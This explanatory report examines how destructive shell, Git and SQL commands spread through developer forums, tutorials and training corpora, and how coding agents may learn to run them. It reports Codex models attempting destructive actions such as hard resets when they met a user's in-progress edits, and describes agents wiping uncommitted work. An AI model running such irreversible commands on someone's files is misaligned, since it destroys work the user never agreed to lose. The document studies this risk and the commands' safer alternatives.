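# Destructive commands in developer forums and documentation as a source of coding agents' habits

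## What the commands destroy and how coding agents are trained

A coding agent is a language model that works on software for someone by reading files, editing code and running commands in a terminal. The software around the model, called its harness, gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and enforces permissions. Most of the commands an agent runs do no lasting harm, but a few, called destructive commands, delete or overwrite data in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. The best known are `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fdx`, `git push --force` and `DROP DATABASE`. Developers have recommended these commands to one another for years in forum answers, tutorials and READMEs (the introductory files of software projects). They often recommend them as command idioms, which are commands or short sequences that people repeat as the standard answer to a common problem.

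If an agent runs `git reset --hard` in a folder where someone has an afternoon of uncommitted work, that work can be lost. The model may have learned to do this from the text it read, or from later training in which it practised programming tasks and earned rewards for finishing them. A developer would change the text in the first case and the practice tasks in the second. Users have recorded real deletions of this kind, and at least one developer has seen the tendency in its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists four of the five commands as data-loss risks that can arise from a request as mild as "clean the folder". It also reports that Codex models, the company's coding agents, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the agents were working. This finding identifies a trigger for the behaviour but does not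 show whether the behaviour came from the text or the later training.

### Five commands

`rm` deletes files on Linux and similar systems. According to GNU's *rm(1)*, `-r` extends the deletion to directories and everything inside them, and `-f` makes the command skip missing files and never ask for confirmation. There is no undo, though someone with enough expertise and time might recover part of the contents. By default, `rm` will not remove the root directory `/`, but this does not protect a home folder or a project.

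Three of the commands belong to Git, the version control system that most software projects use to keep their history. Git stores snapshots of a project, called commits, in a hidden `.git` folder inside the project's folder. To stage a change, `git add` copies the current version of a file into a waiting area called the index. `git commit` then turns the contents of the index into a snapshot. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work, and `HEAD` stands for the commit the user is currently on. Files that nobody has added are called untracked. Projects also keep a list of files for Git to ignore, typically build output and files containing passwords.

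According to Git's manual page, `git reset --hard` points the current branch at a chosen commit (by default `HEAD`, which leaves the branch where it is) and overwrites the index and all tracked files to match. `git clean` removes untracked files, which `git reset` mostly leaves alone, from the current directory downwards. According to its manual page, it does nothing without `-f` in the default configuration, `-d` extends it to untracked directories, and `-x` extends it to ignored files.

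`git push` sends commits to a shared copy of the repository on a server, called the remote. It normally stops with an error if the remote branch has commits that the local branch lacks, such as a colleague's. The `--force` flag disables this check, which can cause the remote to lose commits. The flag applies to every branch in the push, so under some settings it can overwrite branches that the user did not mean to change.

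`DROP DATABASE` is a command in SQL, the language of most databases. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, it removes the database's catalog entries and deletes the directory that holds the data. Only the owner can run it, and it fails while anyone else is connected unless the owner adds the option `FORCE`. PostgreSQL's manual page *DROP DATABASE* states that the operation "cannot be undone".

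The usual forms of `rm -rf`, `git clean -fdx` and `git push --force` include the flag that turns off the tool's own safety check, so a person or model that copies the whole command also copies the override. `git reset --hard` has no check to turn off, although the less familiar `git reset --keep` aborts when a file it would need to change has local edits.

### One repository, six things to lose

A developer has a small project on her laptop. She has committed a fix to `login.py` but not pushed it, staged a change to `billing.py`, and saved a half-finished edit to `report.py` without staging it. `notes.md` is an untracked file of test results, and `.env`, which Git ignores, holds the database password. A colleague has pushed a commit to the same branch on the server, and she has not fetched it. The table shows what four commands do to each item and where to look for a copy of anything that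 disappears.

| Item | `git reset --hard` | `git clean -fdx` | `git push --force` | `rm -rf` on the project folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpushed commit (`login.py`) | Safe; with `HEAD~1` it drops off the branch: reflog, or `git fsck` | Safe | Safe, and now on the server too | Gone: backup |
| Staged change (`billing.py`) | Gone: `git fsck` | Safe | Safe | Gone: backup |
| Unstaged edit (`report.py`) | Gone: backup | Safe | Safe | Gone: backup |
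| Untracked file (`notes.md`) | Safe, unless the target commit has a file at that path | Gone: backup | Safe | Gone: backup |
| Ignored file (`.env`) | Safe, with the same exception | Gone: backup | Safe | Gone: backup |
| Colleague's commit on the server | Safe | Safe | Drops off the branch: another clone | Safe |

Lost commits are easier to recover than other lost work. Git's reflog records each update to the tip of a branch, so it still lists commits that the branch no longer contains. In an example from Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a hard reset moves a branch of five commits back to the third. `git reflog` shows the identifier of the newest lost commit, and creating a new branch there restores both lost commits. Even after the reflog is deleted, `git fsck`, which checks Git's store of objects, finds the commit and lists it as "dangling", meaning that nothing points to it. But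 by default, a reflog entry for a commit outside the current branch expires after 30 days, and routine housekeeping can later remove the commit itself.

A staged change may be recoverable even after `git reset --hard`. Suppose she staged one version of `billing.py` and then kept editing, leaving version A on disk, version B in the index and version C in the last commit. After the reset, all three places hold C. Version A is lost, but version B usually survives because `git add` had already copied it into Git's object store, and the reset removed only the reference to it. The reflog can't recover B, since no branch ever pointed to it. However, `git fsck --lost-found` writes the contents of dangling objects out as files, according to Git's documentation. She gets back the text of `billing.py` without its name, probably among other recovered files, and by default she can count on it for only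 two weeks after staging.

Git never had a copy of the unstaged edit to `report.py`, so it has nothing to recover. The programming blog The Universe of Discourse describes Git as designed to make losing work very difficult, except for uncommitted changes. That exception is slightly too broad, because staged changes can sometimes be recovered, but it holds for `report.py`. It also holds for `notes.md` and `.env` after `git clean -fdx`.

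A forced push damages the shared copy and leaves her laptop untouched. She cannot use her reflog to recover a commit she never fetched. The colleague who wrote it presumably still has it, though, and *My guide to using the Git push command safely* recommends asking someone who pulled the branch shortly before the accident to push it back. Running `rm -rf` on the project folder is the worst of the four because the folder contains `.git`, so the reflog and the object store are deleted along with the files, and only what she had pushed exists anywhere else.

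"Backup" in the table is also optimistic, because last night's backup does not contain this afternoon's edit. A dropped database can be recovered only from a backup or from a replica that did not repeat the command, and everything written since the last copy is lost.

### Harmless in one folder, ruinous in the next

The commands can still be good advice. Compiling a program fills a directory, often named `build`, with files that the compiler can produce again in minutes. Deleting it with `rm -rf build` often fixes a strange error, and the only loss is the time it takes to recompile. Running the same command on a directory that holds the only copy of a year's measurements destroys a year of work. The two commands may differ only in the path, or not at all if somebody saved their results in `build`.

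In one example in Git's manual, a user pulls in other people's changes, gets many conflicts and runs `git reset --hard` to clear them. In the next, the user has local edits in the same folder, and the manual advises against `--hard` because it would discard those edits, and recommends `git reset --merge`. The manual is less careful about `git clean`. It describes `-x` as a way to remove all build products, and `-X`, which deletes only ignored files, as a way to rebuild from scratch while keeping "manually created files". Both descriptions assume that ignored files are generated, but a `.env` file is ignored and written by hand, and either option deletes it.

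*Mastering Git* (Packt) adds that Git cannot distinguish an accidental `git reset --hard` from a deliberate one. The difference depends on the state of the folder and what its owner wants, so the command is a mistake only when it doesn't fit the situation. The number of times an agent runs `git reset --hard` is therefore a poor measure of how careful it is. A better measure is how often it does so with uncommitted work present, and whether it checked first. An agent can check easily with `git status`, which lists staged, unstaged and untracked changes, and `git clean -n`, which shows what a clean would delete without deleting it. For pushes, it can use `--force-with-lease`, which fails if the remote branch has moved since the user last fetched it.

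### What each stage of training could teach

Developers build a coding agent in stages, and each stage could shape how it handles these commands.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it in a very large collection of text, the corpus. Each time a complaint about a broken merge is followed by `git reset --hard` in the corpus, training makes that continuation slightly more probable after similar complaints. Pretraining can teach what the command does, which problems people answer with it, and any warnings included in the text. But the text rarely records the state of the user's folder, such as whether the person asking for help on a forum had a half-finished `report.py`.

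Later in pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller, selected mixture with more code, mathematics and well-explained answers, a stage called mid-training. The objective is still next-token prediction, but command idioms that are common in the selected material now influence the model more. The result is the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or agent. If the mixture includes transcripts of older agents at work, the base model's tendencies already reflect those agents' behavior as well as human advice.

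In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen example transcripts, many of them written by other models. These transcripts show commands inside a working session, with file listings before and error messages after. The model learns to imitate what the agent does in them, whether it runs `git status` and asks before discarding anything or opens with `git reset --hard` to get a clean start. If the developer selects transcripts only by whether the task succeeded, a reckless step that happened to do no damage stays in the training set.

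In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from examples. An automatic procedure scores each attempt, often by running the project's tests, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt, including every command the agent ran, is called a rollout. Rollouts usually take place in a container, an isolated copy of a computing environment that the developer discards afterwards. The container ordinarily holds nobody's uncommitted work and no irreplaceable `.env` file. If `git clean -fdx` removes a stale file and the tests then pass, the score goes up, and it doesn't account for what the same command could have destroyed elsewhere.

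Developers can fill the training container with work that a destructive command would erase. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits in the middle of rollouts, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. RL can thus make a destructive command more or less frequent, depending on what the tasks contain and how they are scored. Sandboxing the agent after release does not make up for a destructive habit learned in training. By default, the Codex sandbox restricts file edits to the user's current workspace, which protects the rest of the machine but not work inside the workspace, such as the unstaged edit to `report.py`.

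An inherited habit is a tendency the base model already has because of its pretraining text. A reinforced habit is one that became more frequent because RL rewarded rollouts containing it. A habit can be both. Suppose a base model, given a half-finished merge and uncommitted edits, continues with `git reset --hard` in 2 cases out of 100, and the trained agent does so in 20. The pretraining text may account for the first 2, and without them RL would have had little to reward, since it can strengthen only behavior the model already produces. RL may not account for all of the other 18, because supervised fine-tuning also happens between the two measurements. A habit that first appears during supervised fine-tuning fits neither definition. Separating the contributions requires testing checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from before and after each stage, using the same folder in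 the same state each time.

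## Destructive commands in forum answers, tutorials and READMEs

Destructive commands keep appearing in answers to the same few questions: how to undo recent commits, how to make `git pull` overwrite local files, how to push after a rebase, and how to repair a broken build. Pages that answer the same question often give the same commands. They differ more in whether they include safeguards, such as a warning, a backup step or a less destructive command to try first.

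### Undoing recent commits

`git reset` can undo commits without changing the files in the working directory. With `--soft`, it only moves the branch back, while without an option it also resets the index. *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of Git's official book, identifies `--hard` as the only option that makes the command dangerous.

GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) advises a developer who wants to erase the last three commits, all unpushed, to run `git reset` or `git reset --hard` followed by the identifier of the last good commit. It calls the plain version the safest, but adds that people often want to undo the commits and the changes in one step, which `--hard` does. It doesn't warn here that `--hard` also discards other, uncommitted edits. The previous entry does warn about losing uncommitted edits, but it covers `git checkout -- <file>`, which discards the edits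 to a single file. A reader who goes straight from a search engine to the reset entry may never see that warning.

The same guide has a recipe for moving commits from `master` to a new branch. The developer creates the branch `feature`, runs `git reset --hard origin/master`, and switches to `feature`, "with all of your recent work intact". The commits are intact, but the reset has overwritten any uncommitted edits. *Oh Shit, Git!?!*, a site of Git rescues that volunteers have translated into 28 languages, has nearly the same recipe with `git reset HEAD~ --hard`, and its only caution concerns commits that the reader has already pushed. Neither recipe needs a hard reset. The developer can switch to the new branch first, which keeps the uncommitted edits, and then run `git branch -f master origin/master`, which moves the old branch without changing any files.

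Other guides begin with forms of `git reset` that keep the files. Sentry's *Undo the Most Recent Local Git Commits Safely* starts with the default reset, and DeployHQ's *How do I undo the most recent local commits in Git?* starts with `--soft`. For commits already pushed to the server, GitHub recommends `git revert`, which adds a commit that reverses the old one without changing the existing history.

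`git reset --keep` may be the reset option that best fits the usual case and the one people teach least. In adamj.eu's *Git* (2024), a developer has committed a change to `cloud.svg` and has an uncommitted edit to `rainbow.svg`. Resetting to the previous commit with `--hard` undoes the committed change and destroys the uncommitted edit, while `--keep` undoes the committed change and leaves the edit in place. The author, who wrote a book on Git, recalls learning from many references that covered only `--soft` and `--hard`, and discovering `--keep` much later in a "brief and oblique" passage of the documentation.

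### Forcing a pull over local files

`git pull` fetches new commits from the server and merges them into the current branch. If the merge would overwrite uncommitted edits or an untracked file, Git stops with an error naming the files. *How do I force git pull to overwrite local files?*, from the makers of the Git client Tower, describes this as a safety mechanism and explains that `git pull --force` does not switch it off. Developers who want to overwrite their files anyway need a longer sequence of commands, which has become a command idiom.

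Someone who asks how to force a pull almost always has local files at risk, because those files caused the error, whereas someone who asks how to undo a commit may have no uncommitted work. Advice pages about the pull error therefore repeatedly recommend commands that destroy the unsaved work the error protects.

Guides to forcing a `git pull` differ on whether to save or discard local changes. Sentry's *Force Git Pull to Overwrite Local Files* recommends `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside for later, and calls it the simplest and safest way. Tower also puts stashing first, and offers `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` to people who are sure they don't need their changes. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, starts with `git fetch --all`, `git reset --hard origin/main` and `git clean -fd`, and covers stashing last.

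Suppose the developer with the half-finished `report.py` follows freeCodeCamp's main steps. The reset overwrites her edits to `report.py` and `billing.py`, and the clean deletes `notes.md`. Her `.env` survives only because the clean command lacks `-x`. freeCodeCamp warns about losing uncommitted changes, but not about losing commits. The reset also moves her branch to her colleague's commit, so the branch no longer contains her unpushed fix to `login.py`. She could recover the fix from the reflog if she noticed it was missing.

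freeCodeCamp's safer version is to run `git stash`, carry out the same steps, and restore the changes with `git stash pop`. By default, however, `git stash` takes only tracked files. It would save `report.py` and `billing.py` and leave `notes.md` in the folder, where `git clean -fd` would delete it. Tower uses `git stash --include-untracked`, which saves all three. It also follows the stash with an ordinary `git pull` instead of a reset, so the fix to `login.py` stays on the branch. Both pages advise stashing first, and in this folder only one of them saves everything.

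Stashing has a drawback too. Happy Git with R's *Pull, but you have local work*, a chapter of an online book for users of the statistics language R, notes that if the local edits overlap with the incoming ones, `git stash pop` produces a merge conflict. The developer then has to resolve it by hand and has gained nothing by stashing. Part of the appeal of a hard reset is presumably that it never causes this conflict, since it leaves no local edits.

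*Reset and Sync local Repo with Remote*, which christopher-paul-shaw posted to GitHub's snippet-sharing service, gives the shortest version of the idiom: `git fetch origin && git reset --hard origin/master && git clean -f -d`. The `&&` starts each command as soon as the previous one succeeds, so nobody gets a chance to look at the folder in between. The post has no explanation beyond its title. davidwalsh.name's *Reset a Branch to Remote State with git* recommends the same fetch and reset, without the clean, for a branch spoiled by a bad merge or commit. It explains the two commands without a warning, but its author wants to discard the recent commits.

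A hard reset can even restore deleted files. On the Git mailing list, someone who had deleted many working files asked how to restore them from the last commit. Ramachandra recommended `git reset --hard` and added, "Use with extreme caution." The reset would restore the missing files, but it would also overwrite any other edits made since that commit.

### Pushing after a rebase

A rebase moves a developer's commits onto the newest version of another branch. Git cannot alter a commit in place, so it writes new copies with new identifiers. If the developer had already pushed the originals, the server's branch now has commits that the local branch lacks, and Git rejects the next push. Mills (2018), in *using --force-with-lease after git rebase*, asked the Git mailing list why this happened on a feature branch after an ordinary rebase. The check is meant to protect other people's commits, but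 here it is protecting the developer's own outdated ones. A forced push is a normal last step of the procedure, and the developer only has to choose which kind to use.

GitLab, another host of Git repositories, changed its advice on force-pushing. The older version of its guide, *Introduction to Git rebase and force-push*, gives `git push --force` first, cautions against forcing on shared branches, and then offers `--force-with-lease` as a safer alternative. The newer version, *Rebase and resolve merge conflicts*, uses `--force-with-lease` as the standard step and does not include plain `--force` as a command. The older version remains online in GitLab's documentation archive. Git added `--force-with-lease` in 2013, so answers written before then could not have recommended it.

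Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, describes the safer flag, `--force-with-lease`, as `--force` "with the seatbelt on". The protection fails if the developer's editor fetches automatically in the background, as Visual Studio Code can. The local record of the server's branch then includes a colleague's latest commit even though the developer has never looked at it, so the push goes through and deletes that commit from the branch.

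### Build folders, packages and databases

Advice about broken builds often starts with a small deletion and moves on to a larger one. PyTorch (2023), a wiki page for people who compile the machine-learning library themselves, first suggests running `rm -rf build` from the top-level directory. If that doesn't help, it tells readers to commit any changes they want to keep and then run a series of commands that includes `git clean -xdf`. Committing first would protect the developer's `notes.md` but not her `.env`, because `git add` normally refuses ignored files and `-x` deletes them.

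A reply on the mailing list of Racket, a programming language, also suggested a command that deletes more than the problem required. A developer had reported that deleting the `racket/build` directory solved a compilation problem, and asked for a command that would do this automatically. Garnock-Jones (2014), in *"make clean" target for top-level makefile?*, replied that `git clean -fxd` had worked well for a few years, and noted in brackets that it deletes all untracked files, not just the build directory.

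*Clean the build*, part of the documentation of a project built on the emulators QEMU and gem5, suggests trying the `--clean` option of the individual build scripts before running `rm -rf out`. The project keeps all its build output under `out/`, so deleting that directory is the "coarsest and most effective" remedy, but it forces a full rebuild for every type of processor. The reason for caution is the time a rebuild takes, which is the right reason as long as `out/` contains nothing but output.

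JavaScript developers run `rm -rf node_modules && npm install` to delete the folder where the package manager npm installs a project's libraries and download them again. This takes a few minutes, and any patches somebody has made to the libraries by hand are lost. Dockerfiles, the scripts that build container images, often include `rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/*`, which makes the image smaller by removing the package lists that the installer apt has downloaded. That command runs inside the image being built, where it normally cannot reach the developer's own files.

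A database command may not name the database it will delete. In the web framework Rails, `bin/rails db:reset` drops the current database, rebuilds its tables from the project's files and loads sample data. On a developer's laptop, this clears test records. But settings stored elsewhere determine which database is current, and the same command would destroy customers' records if those settings pointed to a live system. Rails therefore refuses by default to drop a database marked as production.

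### What the advice takes for granted

Most of this advice is sound for the person who asked for it. Someone who wants to force a pull has just read an error message listing the files at stake, has decided that the server's version is the one to keep, and will bear the loss if that decision was wrong. The person answering cannot see the folder and reasonably leaves the judgement to its owner. The commands are then safe on conditions that the pages seldom state:

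- The person running the command knows which uncommitted and untracked files are in the folder, and has already saved the ones worth keeping.
- Ignored files are all generated, so a rebuild will bring them back.
- The server's copy of the branch is complete and correct.
- Nobody else has work in the folder or on the branch.
- The terminal is in the right directory and its settings point to the right database.
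- A person is watching and will stop if something looks wrong.

People also break these conditions when no language model is involved. In *Git Sync*, a discussion among developers of the health-data standard FHIR, Grieve (2020) wanted a command for a batch file that would "get rid of any issue" and make a local copy match the server. Grieve had found the Stack Overflow question on forcing a pull but could not tell whether its many answers were equivalent. A colleague, Lloyd McKenzie, instead opened the list of changed files, selected them, and deleted or reverted them. With McKenzie's routine, the user sees the file names each time, whereas a batch file would run the same deletion even when the folder was in a state Grieve had not anticipated.

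When a coding agent works in someone else's project, as with the batch file, the person who bears the loss is not the one choosing the command. Unlike the batch file, the agent can inspect the folder first, but `git status` would show only that `notes.md` is untracked, not that it holds the only record of a week's tests. The advice pages do not discuss how to find that out, because their readers already know what their own files contain.

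### Where the warnings stand

Many of these pages do warn their readers, though the warnings vary in position and in what they cover.

| Page and purpose | Destructive command | Warning | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| freeCodeCamp: force a pull | `git reset --hard origin/main`, `git clean -fd` | Before the first command, and again after each of these two | `git stash`, at the end |
| Tower: force a pull | `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd` | After both commands | `git stash --include-untracked`, first |
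| *Oh Shit, Git!?!*: match the server | `git reset --hard origin/master`, `git clean -d --force` | Just before the commands | None |
| *Oh Shit, Git!?!*: move a commit to a new branch | `git reset HEAD~ --hard` | Afterwards, about pushed commits only | None |
| GitHub: undo three commits | `git reset --hard <SHA>` | None in that entry | Plain `git reset`, first |
| christopher-paul-shaw: match the server | `git reset --hard origin/master`, `git clean -f -d` | None | None |
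| GitLab, older guide: push after a rebase | `git push --force` | After the command | `--force-with-lease`, afterwards |
| PyTorch: repair a build | `git clean -xdf` | Before the command | Commit first |
| Garnock-Jones: repair a build | `git clean -fxd` | Afterwards, in brackets | None |

A dozen or so pages cannot show how common each arrangement is on the web, but they do show that counting warnings would give too simple a picture. A prominent warning can omit the most important loss, as freeCodeCamp's recipe does with the unpushed commit. Tower's warning is accurate but comes after the commands, so a reader who copies them one by one has run both before reaching it.

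Copying a block of code into a terminal or script also separates the commands from any warning outside the block. *Oh Shit, Git!?!* has one warning inside a block, a code comment telling readers never to amend public commits, but its warning about hard resets is in the prose above the commands. Later processing of a page can also separate commands from warnings, particularly when the warning was in a reader's comment.

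Instructions to check something before running a command seem rarer than warnings. A warning to "be careful" leaves readers to work out what the danger is. GitHub's guide suggests running `git diff`, which shows what would be lost, before discarding a file's edits with `git checkout -- <file>`. It suggests no comparable check for the hard reset, which can discard edits to every tracked file at once.

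Many other pages are mainly about the danger. A 2010 post on The Universe of Discourse warns that `git reset --hard` at the wrong moment can destroy a day's work, and complains that Git's manual explains the command unusually badly. How-To Geek explains that a hard reset throws away uncommitted changes and offers two ways to keep them, a stash or a separate branch, before giving the commands. It also says that a hard reset is often necessary to clean a repository properly. A person or model could learn the command together with the caution from these pages.

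Guides to recovering lost work have a less certain effect. Atlassian introduces its collection of Git rescues with a colleague's remark that Git "never actually lets you change anything" and only creates new objects. This is a fair description of commits, and it helps a reader who has lost work. But it doesn't apply to edits that Git never stored, so it could make a hard reset seem easier to reverse than it is.

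### What researchers have measured on Stack Overflow

Researchers have done more systematic studies of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, than of the rest of this material. The studies described here cover program code, not Git or shell commands, so they apply to destructive advice only by analogy.

Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, looked for code that had become outdated after someone copied it to the site. They used two programs that detect duplicated code to compare 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with 111 open-source projects, then examined 2,289 matching pairs by hand. In 153 pairs, they found strong evidence that someone had copied the code from the project to Stack Overflow. In 100 of those, the project had since changed its code but the answer still had the old version, and 10 of these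 outdated snippets were buggy and harmful to reuse.

One of their examples is a function for displaying file sizes, which an answerer copied from the data-processing system Hadoop in 2009. Hadoop's developers rewrote the function in 2013 to remove a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. The answer still had the old version in October 2017, and people had viewed the question 2,886 times by then.

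The two-thirds share of outdated code applies to snippets with a traceable origin in those projects, not to Stack Overflow answers in general. Outdated code is also not necessarily dangerous, as only about 7% of the 153 snippets were harmful. The researchers also emailed a survey to 607 answerers with high reputations on the site and received 201 replies. Of these respondents, 131 had been told at some time that their code was outdated, and 26 of the 131 rarely or never fixed it. In a separate survey of 87 visitors, recruited mostly through social media and programming groups, 66% reported problems from reusing snippets, including solutions that did not match their situation.

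That last complaint is the closest to the problem with `git reset --hard`, where the command works as described but is run in the wrong folder. The code comparison could not have caught such a case. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues did not search for shell commands, and they considered only snippets of at least ten lines, which would have excluded every command sequence quoted above.

Their evidence on how code spreads is more useful. They identified 214 snippets that might violate the licence of the original software, and found them 7,112 times in 2,427 projects on GitHub. Licence violations are unrelated to data loss, but these figures show how widely a short piece of code can be copied into public repositories. Correcting the original answer would not change those copies. A cleanup script containing `rm -rf` could spread in the same way, though the study did not measure this.

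In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they examined were probably already obsolete when posted. They found that only 20.5% were ever updated after someone pointed out the problem. Both percentages cover only obsolete answers, so they do not show how much of the site is out of date. Answers about some technologies, including Node.js and Android, were more likely to become obsolete.

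Outdated answers that recommend destructive commands can be harder to recognize than those that rely on a discontinued library. An answer that uses a discontinued library will often fail when someone tries it, which prompts the reader to look elsewhere. `git push --force` still works as it did in 2010. An answer from that year is obsolete only in that it omits `--force-with-lease`, and a reader who runs the old command successfully has no reason to suspect that a better one exists. Many such answers will still recommend the older flag if their authors revise them as seldom as Zhang and colleagues found for obsolete answers generally.

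Security research has found a similar trade-off between getting a task done and doing it safely. According to earlier work that Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues cite, Stack Overflow helped Android developers solve problems faster than other resources did, but offered less secure code than books or the official documentation. The comparison with deleted files is imperfect, because an insecure app can run for years without its developer noticing, while someone who loses an afternoon's edits usually notices and has good reason to return to the answer and complain. This may explain how common warnings about lost work are on these pages.

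## How the advice enters training data and how to count it

A warning on a web page can affect a model only if it enters the training data along with the command. Model developers extract the text from pages, discard most of it, remove duplicates and repeat the parts they value, and any of these steps can separate a command from its warning.

In an invented Stack Overflow thread from 2012, someone asks how to make `git pull` overwrite local files, and the accepted answer gives `git fetch --all` followed by `git reset --hard origin/master`. A commenter writes that the second command destroyed a day of uncommitted work. A year later, the answerer adds a warning above the commands. A second answer, with fewer votes, recommends `git stash`. The corpus determines how much of this thread a model is trained on.

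### Through a web crawl

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on Dolma 3, a corpus it has published. The pretraining mix has no separate Stack Overflow source, so the thread would have to come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the steps.

First, a program called Resiliparse extracts the text from each page's HTML. It keeps comments and vote counts only if it treats them as part of the page's content. Stack Overflow also shows only a few comments until a visitor asks for more, so the crawler may never have downloaded the comment about the lost day.

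Simple filters then remove pages that are very short, very long, not in English, or full of repetition or symbols. They cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The thread would probably pass because it contains plenty of ordinary prose. A page with little besides a line of commands like the one christopher-paul-shaw posted is less likely to pass.

Deduplication removes three-quarters of the remaining documents. The first round deletes exact copies, and the second deletes all but the most recently crawled of any near-identical documents. If Common Crawl saved the thread in both 2012 and 2014, only the later version, with the added warning, would survive if the two were similar enough to count as copies. A third round removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one copy of each in the corpus. It also deletes short stretches of text between two repeated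 passages. If another site had copied the answer and inserted a one-line caution in the middle, that caution could be deleted along with the text around it.

Deduplication does little to make the command itself rarer. `git reset --hard origin/master` is 30 bytes long, far below the length threshold for deduplication, so a thousand differently worded pages that recommend it can all stay in the training data.

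Finally, the developers sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and repeat the best ones up to seven times. In one example in *Olmo 3*, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also give pages about software development extra weight in the final mix. A classifier assigns the grades by comparing each page with examples of good text, including chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A clear, friendly answer should score well whether or not it mentions uncommitted work. The thread could therefore appear seven times or not at all, for reasons unrelated to the safety of its commands.

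For mid-training, the developers used another 100 billion tokens. About a fifth are code and 22.5% are high-quality pages from Common Crawl. Much of the rest is text that other models wrote or rewrote. For one part, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. The Git thread was probably not among them, but a model that condenses forum answers in this way could easily leave out their caveats.

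### Through a data dump

Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has also released its content as data dumps. Developers who start from a dump choose which parts of a thread to keep.

The developers of StarCoder2, an open family of code models, combined The Stack v2, a large collection of public source code, with other sources, including a Stack Overflow dump from September 2023. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), their format for a thread contains the question and its answers but no comments, so the training data omits the comment reporting the lost day. It still includes the warning that the answerer added later, because the dump has the answer's wording as of 2023.

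The answers appear in random order, each followed by its score and a note if it was the selected answer, so a command like `git reset --hard` comes before the score of the answer that contains it. The developers dropped questions with fewer than three answers and used a classifier to remove threads whose answers didn't match the question. An answer that recommends a destructive command would easily pass that classifier if it addressed the question.

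The Common Pile is a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a fuller version of each thread, with the question, the answers and the comments on both in one document. The accepted answer comes first and the others follow in order of votes, so the document includes the comment, and the advice to stash appears further down. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) uses the same order but makes the comments optional, so two developers who follow that recipe could produce different versions of the same thread, only one of which includes the commenter's warning.

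The Common Pile is less reliable for discussions on GitHub. The database its developers used does not record edits, so every comment appears as first posted. If a maintainer recommends `git clean -fdx` and later edits the comment to warn that it deletes `.env`, the corpus includes the recommendation without the warning.

Another filter may remove recovery advice. The Common Pile's developers filtered out web pages containing curly braces, which are often a sign of stray program code. Git also uses curly braces to refer to entries in the reflog, as in `HEAD@{1}`. The filter could therefore be more likely to remove a page that explains how to recover from a hard reset than a page that recommends one.

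| | Dolma 3 pretraining mix | StarCoder2 (largest model) | Common Pile training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer text | Not separated from web pages (76.1%) | Stack Overflow, 1.1% | Stack Exchange, 13.5% |
| Documentation | Not separated | 0.2%, plus READMEs under source code | Not separated |
| Source code | 6.9% | 84.9% | 13.0% |
| GitHub issues and pull requests | No separate source | 3.4% | 6.1% |
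| Comments on forum answers | Depends on the extraction | Left out | Kept |
| Votes | Depends on the extraction | Printed after each answer | Determine the order |
| Later edits | Newest of near-identical copies | As of September 2023 | Kept for Stack Exchange, lost for GitHub comments |

The percentages for Dolma 3 and the Common Pile count repeated text as many times as the model reads it, while those for StarCoder2 count each text once. Forum text makes up so much of the Common Pile partly because its developers repeated Stack Exchange six times.

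Source code datasets also contain advice. Markdown, the format of most READMEs, makes up 244 of the 1,923 gigabytes of source files used to train StarCoder2's largest model, and shell scripts make up another 13.5. Dolma 3 repeats its GitHub files about three times on average, but its mix favours Python over Markdown.

### What OpenAI discloses

No one outside OpenAI could make such a table for its models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the model's release in the European Union, reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text. It lists general web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code, but not the share of each. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, collected more pages, and the summary describes their sources in broad categories such as technical repositories and "community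 and general-interest sites".

The summary mentions quality filtering and deduplication but doesn't explain how they work. An outsider can't tell whether Stack Overflow is in the corpus, let alone whether its comments are. GPT-6 Astra's training text probably included many pages recommending `git reset --hard`, since Common Crawl contains such pages. It isn't known how often the model was trained on them or which warnings they included.

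OpenAI also discloses two sources of training data that a count of commands on the web would miss. It used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data, and it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex if their privacy settings allow it.

### Searching for an exact command

The first problem in counting commands in a public corpus is its size, since reading through tens of terabytes for each query would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine for training text, avoids this by listing every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of `git reset --hard` are then next to one another in the list, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and last.

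The list takes up several times as much space as the text itself. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a compressed index less than half the size of the text. The index covers 46 terabytes of text from the Pile, an older open corpus; DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus; and three Common Crawl dumps from January to March 2025. Anyone can query it through a web page, which returns counts and the documents containing a string. The search matches raw characters rather than tokens, which suits commands full of hyphens and slashes.

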